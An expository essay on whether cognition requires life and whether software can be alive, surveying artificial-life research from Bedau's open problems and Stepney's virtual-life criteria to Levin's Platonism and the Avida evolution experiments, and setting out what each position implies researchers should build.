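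### Whether an algorithm can decide what is relevant

Johannes Jaeger, John Vervaeke and colleagues argued in 2024 that organisms do something no algorithm can, which the group called relevance realization. An algorithm solves a problem that someone has already defined, but an organism first has to pick out the few things that matter from everything around it. A baker who smells smoke checks the oven and pays no attention to the radio or the colour of a customer's coat. A programmer could add a rule for choosing which facts to consider, but someone would have to decide which facts that rule should consider, and so on without end. The group concluded that relevance realization cannot be formalized, that all organisms do it, even bacteria, and that agency and cognition are therefore not computational.

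The regress arises only if a system must consult a rule before it can treat anything as relevant. Egbert's simulated bacteria are programs, yet they respond only to what affects their metabolism, without consulting any rule about what matters. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that the programmer decided in advance what could affect the metabolism, but that is an objection to how simple this model is, not to algorithms in general.

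A related argument makes a prediction about AI. In 2022 Andrea Roli, Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman observed that nobody can list in advance all the possible uses of an object such as a screwdriver. They inferred that no algorithm can discover new uses, that only organisms can, and that the current algorithmic approach cannot reach true artificial general intelligence. But a program can find members of a set that nobody has listed. For example, programs find new proofs, although no one can list every proof. The parasites in Tierra found a use for their neighbours' copying code that Ray had not written into them.

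The performance of AI systems has also discredited the prediction as a claim about what algorithms can accomplish. By late 2026, AI agents often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and much of the work in such jobs is deciding which files and error messages matter. AI systems had also solved famous mathematical problems for which nobody had known which methods were relevant.

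Its defenders can instead make a claim about what such systems are. According to *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, those who hold this position think that language models may simulate intelligence but lack the grounding that real thought or meaning requires, and that without key properties of life they can only simulate making sense of anything. One could add that the models learned what is relevant from human writing and that people still set most of their tasks. This reply replaces the claim that an algorithm cannot pick out what is relevant with the claim that nothing is relevant to the system itself. The second is Jonas's claim about concern, and no test of ability could confirm or refute it.

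### Levin's rejection of both sides

In *Ingressing Minds* (2026), the American biologist Michael Levin argues that traditional computational views of life and cognition are insufficient, but also that the distinction between organisms and machines is artificial. He therefore rejects the assumption, shared by nearly everyone else in this dispute, that organisms differ from machines if computation cannot fully account for organisms.

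Levin starts from engineered living things that have never existed before. Natural selection did not shape them as wholes, so he asks where their forms and behaviour come from. He answers with a version of Platonism, the view that mathematical truths exist independently of the physical world. The value of π, for example, does not depend on any physical event, but it affects what engineers can build. Levin proposes that there is a structured space of patterns, ranging from static mathematical truths to active patterns that are kinds of minds. He says that some of these patterns "ingress" into a body, which expresses them. He thinks a mind is related to its body as mathematical facts are related to physics. In his view, machines can receive these patterns too, because living things have "no monopoly" on them.

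This proposal would undercut both Rosen and Agüera y Arcas. An algorithm would not fully explain what an organism does, or what a computer does. An engineer could therefore build a machine with a mind without programming the mind into it.

Levin's starting point is weaker than he suggests. An engineered creature may have no history of selection as a whole, but any living cells in it have a very long one. Abilities that evolved for life in one body could produce surprising behaviour in another. It is also unclear how the space of patterns would explain any particular case. The value of π is the same for every object, so it cannot by itself explain why one cluster of cells swims and another does not. The explanation must lie in differences between the clusters, which biologists already study. Levin offers his ideas as hypotheses and says that a research programme based on them has begun. To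 support them, the programme would have to predict something about a new organism or machine that could not be predicted from its parts, their history and ordinary mathematics.

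## What each answer tells researchers to build

Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues argue that the relation among life, cognition and computation "will probably define" the direction of future research in cognitive science and artificial intelligence. If a laboratory could afford only one large project, its choice between software, robots and chemistry would seem to depend on whether cognition requires life and whether a computation can be alive. The answers to these two questions combine into four positions, and a fifth is that organisms do something no computation can.

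| Position | What to build | What counts as evidence | What success would look like | What is only a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition needs life, and a program can be alive | Software that maintains itself and evolves | What happens inside the software, once something there meets the criteria for life | A mind emerges in a living program | Robots and AI systems that are not alive, however clever |
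| Cognition needs life, and no program can be alive | Artificial cells | Experiments in chemistry | An artificial cell that acts to keep itself alive | All software, including simulated cells and evolved agents |
| Cognition does not need life, and a program can be alive | Living software and intelligent machines, as separate projects | Criteria for life in one project, behaviour and its mechanism in the other | Either of the two without the other | Software that only depicts living or thinking |
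| Cognition does not need life, and no program can be alive | Intelligent machines, and artificial cells as a separate project | Behaviour and its mechanism for cognition, chemistry for life | A machine that thinks and is not alive | Every digital organism, considered as an organism |
| Organisms exceed computation | Devices that exploit the physics of their materials | A well-supported theory of a non-computable process, and a device that relies on it | A system that does what no program could do, even slowly | Every simulation of an organism |

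### Minds in living software

Anyone who thinks that cognition needs life and that a program can be alive should try to make software alive before trying to make it intelligent. The best-known research agenda in ALife, *Open Problems in Artificial Life* by Bedau, McCaskill and colleagues, includes this project. It lists 14 problems that came out of the field's seventh international conference, in 2000. The eleventh is to demonstrate "the emergence of intelligence and mind in an artificial living system".

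The authors left open whether life and mind are intrinsically connected, and did not claim that only living things can have minds. They also left open whether studying minds in living systems is simply the most productive method. They hoped that attempts to solve the problem would show how far life or mind is computational. They suggested looking first for flexible behaviour in a changing environment, which is the easiest sign of a mind to detect. Internal states that mean something to the system are harder, and consciousness is the hardest.

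In their second problem, Bedau and colleagues set a demanding standard for life in software. They call for an artificial chemistry, a program in which objects combine by rules as molecules do, that produces collections of molecules able to maintain themselves, replicate and evolve. Self-replicating programs that arise from random code would not be enough. The activity of simpler parts would also have to create and sustain the programs' internal organization and boundaries. The replicators in the BFF soup are not alive by this standard because the system fixes their boundaries, though some other program could meet it.

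The computer scientist Susan Stepney (2025) proposes a more detailed specification in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*. She separates what a living thing must achieve from the general processes that might achieve it and from the particular mechanisms that carry out those processes. Her requirements are autopoiesis, agency and open-ended adaptation, where agency means acting for goals that the system determines itself. She leaves out reproduction and metabolism because she regards them as possible means of meeting these requirements.

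Stepney argues that a system that adapts and chooses its behaviour must store and process information, and so must be cognitive. Everything fully alive is therefore cognitive on her definition, but she does not claim the converse. She writes that the argument over whether a program can be alive "still rages", and assumes for her purposes that virtual life is possible.

Her scheme also allows for degrees of life. The system's own processes may meet a requirement, the programmer may supply it by a "shortcut", or it may be missing. A BFF replicator copies itself with its own code, but the interpreter, the copying instruction and the boundary are all shortcuts. It also has no goals beyond what an observer might read into its copying. Stepney concludes that no virtual system yet meets all three requirements, though some are arguably partially alive.

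Stepney thinks the main obstacle is that researchers study one mechanism at a time. One group may have a good artificial membrane and another a good artificial genome, but nobody can combine them because they exist in virtual worlds with different rules. Chemists, by contrast, all work within the same physics. She recommends a common framework for building such worlds, with some counterpart of energy to provide both resources and limits.

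Several groups have implemented von Neumann's design, in which a machine both follows its description and copies it, and she also reports that the results depended on the software. In Avida, a system of self-copying programs similar to Tierra, the design tended to degenerate into a plain self-copier. In Tierra, mutations easily broke it. The design did better in Stringmol, a "softer" artificial chemistry in which one string copies another, where different parts of the design could mutate successfully.

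Whether a program can be alive affects what a software experiment can show. Roboticists speak of a "reality gap" when a controller that works in simulation fails on a real robot. Stepney points out that virtual life has no such gap, because a virtual organism does not stand for anything outside the computer. If no program can be alive, however, the gap exists, and researchers have to show that their results also hold for living organisms.

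### Minds in living chemistry

If cognition needs life and no program can be alive, researchers who want to build a cognitive system should start with chemistry. The first of the 14 problems in "Open Problems in Artificial Life" (Bedau et al., 2000) is to make a simple organism from molecules. It would need a container, a basic metabolism and primitive genes, and it should replicate, evolve and eventually die. At the time, according to the paper, chemists had made self-copying molecules and self-copying compartments but had not combined them in one evolving system.

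On this position, even a perfect simulation of a cell would be neither alive nor cognitive. The fourth problem on the list is to simulate a single-celled organism over its whole life, with its behaviour emerging from the molecules. Bedau and colleagues estimated that this would require simulations covering at least 10<sup>3</sup> times the volume and 10<sup>12</sup> times the duration of the largest ones then possible. The combined factor of 10<sup>15</sup> is about 50 doublings of computer power, which would take a century at one doubling every two years. The result would be extremely useful to biologists, but a laboratory that wanted to make a mind would not have made one.

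It is less clear what this position implies for robots, which are physical but do not make their own parts. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, addressed roboticists who thought that an AI system needed a body in order for anything to have meaning for it. They replied that a body is not enough as long as a designer decides what counts as success. They proposed two design principles:

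- Constitutive autonomy: the system must generate its own identity as a distinct system, at some level of description.
- Adaptivity: the system must actively regulate its dealings with its surroundings in relation to the limits of its own viability.

An engineer who installs a goal in a robot violates the spirit of the first principle. To follow it, she has to create conditions in which a system with its own goals can form. The phrase "at some level of description" leaves open whether that system must be chemical, so a reader who believes software can be alive could adopt both principles unchanged.

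Di Paolo's 2000 experiment shows how far conventional methods can go. He evolved simulated robots to approach lights, using neurons whose connections changed whenever the neurons' activity left a set range. He then swapped the left and right light sensors. The robots at first moved away from the lights, but their connections kept changing until many approached the lights again, although they had never encountered swapped sensors during evolution. This resembles adaptivity, because a disturbance inside the robot led it to reorganize its behaviour. But Di Paolo had chosen the range, and a robot's continued existence did not depend on its neurons staying within it.

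Researchers have since tried to make the danger to the machine more direct. *Mortal Agents in ALIFE* (2025), a workshop at the ALIFE conference in Kyoto, was about agents with physical bodies, psychological minds and finite lifespans. Its organizers noted that ALife had long studied survival but that mortality in artificial intelligence remained underexplored. The roboticist Minoru Asada gave the keynote, "Pain Towards Death or Survival". The reading list included work by Naoto Yoshida and colleagues, who trained simulated agents to keep their internal states within bounds and found that the agents' behaviour came to depend on those states.

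The list also included a 2022 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who proposed "mortal computation". A normal program can be moved to another computer when its own breaks down. Hinton suggested letting a network learn to use the peculiarities of one piece of hardware. His purpose was to save energy, not to give machines something to care about, but such a network would lose what it had learned when its hardware failed, because it could not simply be copied to another machine.

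Mortal machines would allow the comparison that the early experiments on discriminating robots lacked. A researcher could give the same task to two similar robots, only one of which has to keep itself going. If both solved it the same way, the case that cognition requires life would depend more on philosophical argument. Even the mortal robot would not necessarily be alive, since a car can also wear out.

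*Substrate-Coupled Artificial Life* (2026) proposes asking what causal role the computing hardware plays. The usual division into chemical, mechanical and computational systems is based only on where the artificial organism appears. A program that had to regulate the heat and power of its own chip to survive would still be classed as computational, but it would face a physical danger that Tierra's programs do not. It is debatable whether this would make it alive, but it would be harder to dismiss as only a representation of life.

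### Minds without life

An engineer who thinks that cognition does not need life can ignore metabolism and build whatever perceives, learns or plans best. Her evidence is what the machine does and how it does it, as in the experiments on Beer's agent. Whether a program can be alive makes little difference to this work, but it matters to researchers who want to create life. If programs can be alive, then living software is worth making even if, like moss, it has no mind.

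A researcher who denies that programs can be alive still has to decide whether a simulated agent really perceives or only depicts perceiving, because the denial doesn't settle that question. Perceiving may be like arithmetic, which a program can really do, even if living is like baking, which it can only depict. On that view, a computer could think without being alive, and much of AI research would be about real minds.

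*Hybrid Life*, a series of special sessions at the annual ALife conferences from 2018 to 2022, is an example of another approach. Baltieri and colleagues describe its three themes: general theories of systems and agents, living things extended with artificial parts, and interactions between living and artificial systems. One group put potted plants on wheels so the plants could move to sunny places and grow faster. Another connected rat neurons in a dish to a wheeled robot, and the neurons learned a navigation task.

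A researcher who thinks that cognition needs life can credit the learning to the neurons and regard the robot as their tool, while one who disagrees can regard the neurons and the robot as one cognitive system. Both would run the experiment in the same way, but only the second would have a reason to replace the neurons with electronics next and check whether any cognition remains.

Baltieri and colleagues also recommend studying interaction from the inside. They think a researcher would learn more about a flock of starlings from a robot starling that joins it than from filming it. In a broadly similar study, biologists showed "virtual plankton" to medaka, a small fish, to find out which movements make them attack. Researchers can use such methods to test how an animal responds to an artificial system without first deciding what that system is.

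### Searching for what computation leaves out

If organisms involve more than computation, every program that imitates one leaves something out, and researchers should look for the missing part and build with it. Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues suggest that unconventional computing, which uses the behaviour of chemicals, living cells and other materials to compute, may help in the long run. The evolved circuits that nobody could reproduce in a simplified model are a related case.

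The laboratory would struggle to tell when the search had succeeded. A chemical device might solve a problem faster than any digital computer, or with far less energy, and still do only what a Turing machine could do eventually. Experiments alone could not show whether a device does more than that, so the laboratory would also need a physical theory. It could easily produce useful inventions without ever learning whether its guiding idea was right.

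Quantum effects alone do not take a system beyond computation, because quantum computers compute the same functions as Turing machines. A session on quantum biology at ALIFE 2026 therefore need not be part of this search. Its organizers asked whether effects such as tunnelling, in which a particle crosses a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb, could make artificial cells and agents more sensitive or robust. They also proposed testing these effects in ALife's computer models, which makes sense only if a computer can simulate them well enough.

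This position leaves open whether cognition needs life, and it does not quite rule out living programs. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands conjecture that the non-computable part is responsible for agency. If so, simpler forms of life might lack that part, and a program could be alive in the way a bacterium is without ever making a decision.

### One glider, one droplet and one self-copying program

Researchers who hold different positions agree on how these systems behave but describe them differently. Beer's glider keeps its organization while it crosses the grid, the oil droplet moves towards more alkaline water, and the BFF program copies itself over its neighbours.

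| Position | Glider | Oil droplet | Self-copying program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition needs life, and a program can be alive | Alive if self-maintenance is enough for life, and otherwise not cognitive | Not alive, so not cognitive | Alive if replication and evolution are enough for life, and otherwise not cognitive |
| Cognition needs life, and no program can be alive | A model of how an organism maintains itself | Not alive or cognitive, but a possible step towards an artificial cell | A model of heredity and selection |
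| Cognition does not need life, and a program can be alive | Possibly alive, and cognitive only if its few responses are enough | Possibly cognitive, though not alive | Possibly alive, with little sign of cognition |
| Cognition does not need life, and no program can be alive | Not alive, and a borderline case of cognition at best | Possibly cognitive, though not alive | Neither alive nor, on present evidence, cognitive |
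| Organisms exceed computation | Fully computable, so it lacks whatever organisms add | Worth studying for its chemistry, though nothing suggests that it is non-computable | Fully computable, so it lacks whatever organisms add |

The droplet is a physical system, not a program, so we can describe it without deciding whether a program can be alive. It does not make its own parts or replenish its fuel, and few people would call it alive. Whether it is cognitive therefore depends on whether cognition needs life and on how much a system must do to count as cognitive. The droplet is a better test of the continuity claim than either of the programs, because with a program it is hard to separate the question of whether cognition needs life from the question of whether a program can be alive.

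Even if programs can be alive, researchers still need a definition of life to decide whether the glider or the self-copying program qualifies. A definition based on autopoiesis favours the glider, while Ray's definition, based on replication and open-ended evolution, favours the self-copying program. By Stepney's definition, neither is fully alive. *Origins of life* observes that whether virtual life is possible at all depends at least partly on the definition.

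ALife researchers returned to this problem at ALIFE 2026, where Stepney presented her engineering definition in a session called "What is Life?". She, Rasmussen and three others also organized a workshop on defining life and detecting its onset. According to the workshop's description, the goal is consensus "where possible" and otherwise a clear account of the conflicts. This goal is sensible because researchers who want different things from a definition will probably not agree on one.

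### What these researchers conclude about AI minds

Bedau and colleagues wrote in 2000 that many people thought it only a matter of time before ALife produced machines that were alive and intelligent and had purposes of their own. Froese and Ziemke thought existing robots lacked genuine agency because the robots' goals came from outside, but the principles they proposed describe what an artificial agent would need and do not rule one out.

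Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues do not equate machine intelligence with the cognition of living things, and they recommend remaining agnostic about which systems experience anything. Stepney draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people can often understand a system best by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. She asks who can say when an artificial system's aims are real if this approach works for it. The organizers of the 2026 workshop on defining life expect "living AI agents in cyberspace" in the foreseeable future, but only someone who thinks that all life is cognitive could conclude that such agents have minds from the fact that they are alive alone.

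None of these authors offers a test that would settle whether a current AI system has a mind. If cognition needs life, a language model's performance, however good, is no evidence of a mind unless the model is also alive. Otherwise the performance is evidence, though researchers would still want to know how the model produces it.

### Work that goes ahead either way

Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues' claim about the direction of research would be most convincing if people with different answers had built different things. Sometimes they have. Ray wrote Tierra, while Varela placed his hopes in chemistry. But believing that software can be alive did not stop researchers from working on chemical life. Rasmussen set out the argument for life in a computer, Bedau held that a simulation could create a literally living thing, and Packard worked on computation at the edge of chaos. In 2009 all three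 were among the editors of *Protocells*, a book about making simple living cells from chemicals. Varela also worked with software, helping to write the 1974 program.

The field has also worked for long periods without an answer. The organizers of the 2026 workshop recall that definitions of life were a central theme at the first few ALife meetings. Researchers then grew tired of hypothetical discussion and put it aside until they had more results. Over the next decades they made protocells, moving droplets and digital ecologies.

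Digital evolution is the clearest case of work that does not depend on the answer. In 2003 Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami used Avida to study how evolution produces complex features. Their programs received extra processor time for performing logical operations on binary numbers. The hardest operation, "equals", compares two numbers digit by digit and shows where they match. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the researchers also rewarded simpler operations, and in none of 50 when they rewarded only "equals".

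The experiment supports Darwin's idea that complex features evolve through simpler ones that are useful for other reasons. Researchers would use the same controls and count the same populations whether or not they thought the programs were alive. They can also agree that the programs really copy themselves, vary and compete. Either way, they need a further argument before applying the result to animals, because even a living program might evolve quite differently from an animal.

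Much other work also does not require anyone to decide whether programs live or think. Among the problems that Bedau and colleagues listed, this is true of predicting how ecosystems will evolve after human interference, modelling how culture and biological evolution affect each other, and explaining how information flows through evolving systems. It is also true of simulating a whole cell, since biologists could learn from the simulation even if it is only a model. In *The View from Elsewhere*, a paper with Bullock and colleagues that grew out of a 2001 workshop, Michael Wheeler argued that ALife simulations are best understood as close relatives of the mathematical models that biologists already use. The simulations can drop unrealistic assumptions, such as infinite populations, that modellers make only to keep the mathematics manageable.

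Wheeler was replying to Dennett, who had described ALife programs as thought experiments that a computer checks. *Artificial Life as Experimental Philosophy* (2026), the call for a special session at ALIFE 2026, takes up Dennett's idea and expresses regret that philosophers have not engaged with the field as he expected. Its questions include what researchers are doing when they simulate something, what they can learn from rules they made up, and whether artificial life could ever really be alive. The call presents these as questions that experiments may help to answer, so researchers need not settle them before they start experimenting. Bedau and colleagues had taken the same view of questions about mind in 2000.

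So the strong claim is wrong about much of what ALife researchers do. It is closer to right about projects that aim to make something alive or something with a mind, because there the answer affects which materials are worth the money, when the work is finished and what researchers may do afterwards. The last of the 14 problems is to establish ethical principles for ALife, including the responsible treatment of new forms of life. For example, a researcher can delete Avida populations without ethical concern, provided that nothing in them was alive in a way that matters morally.
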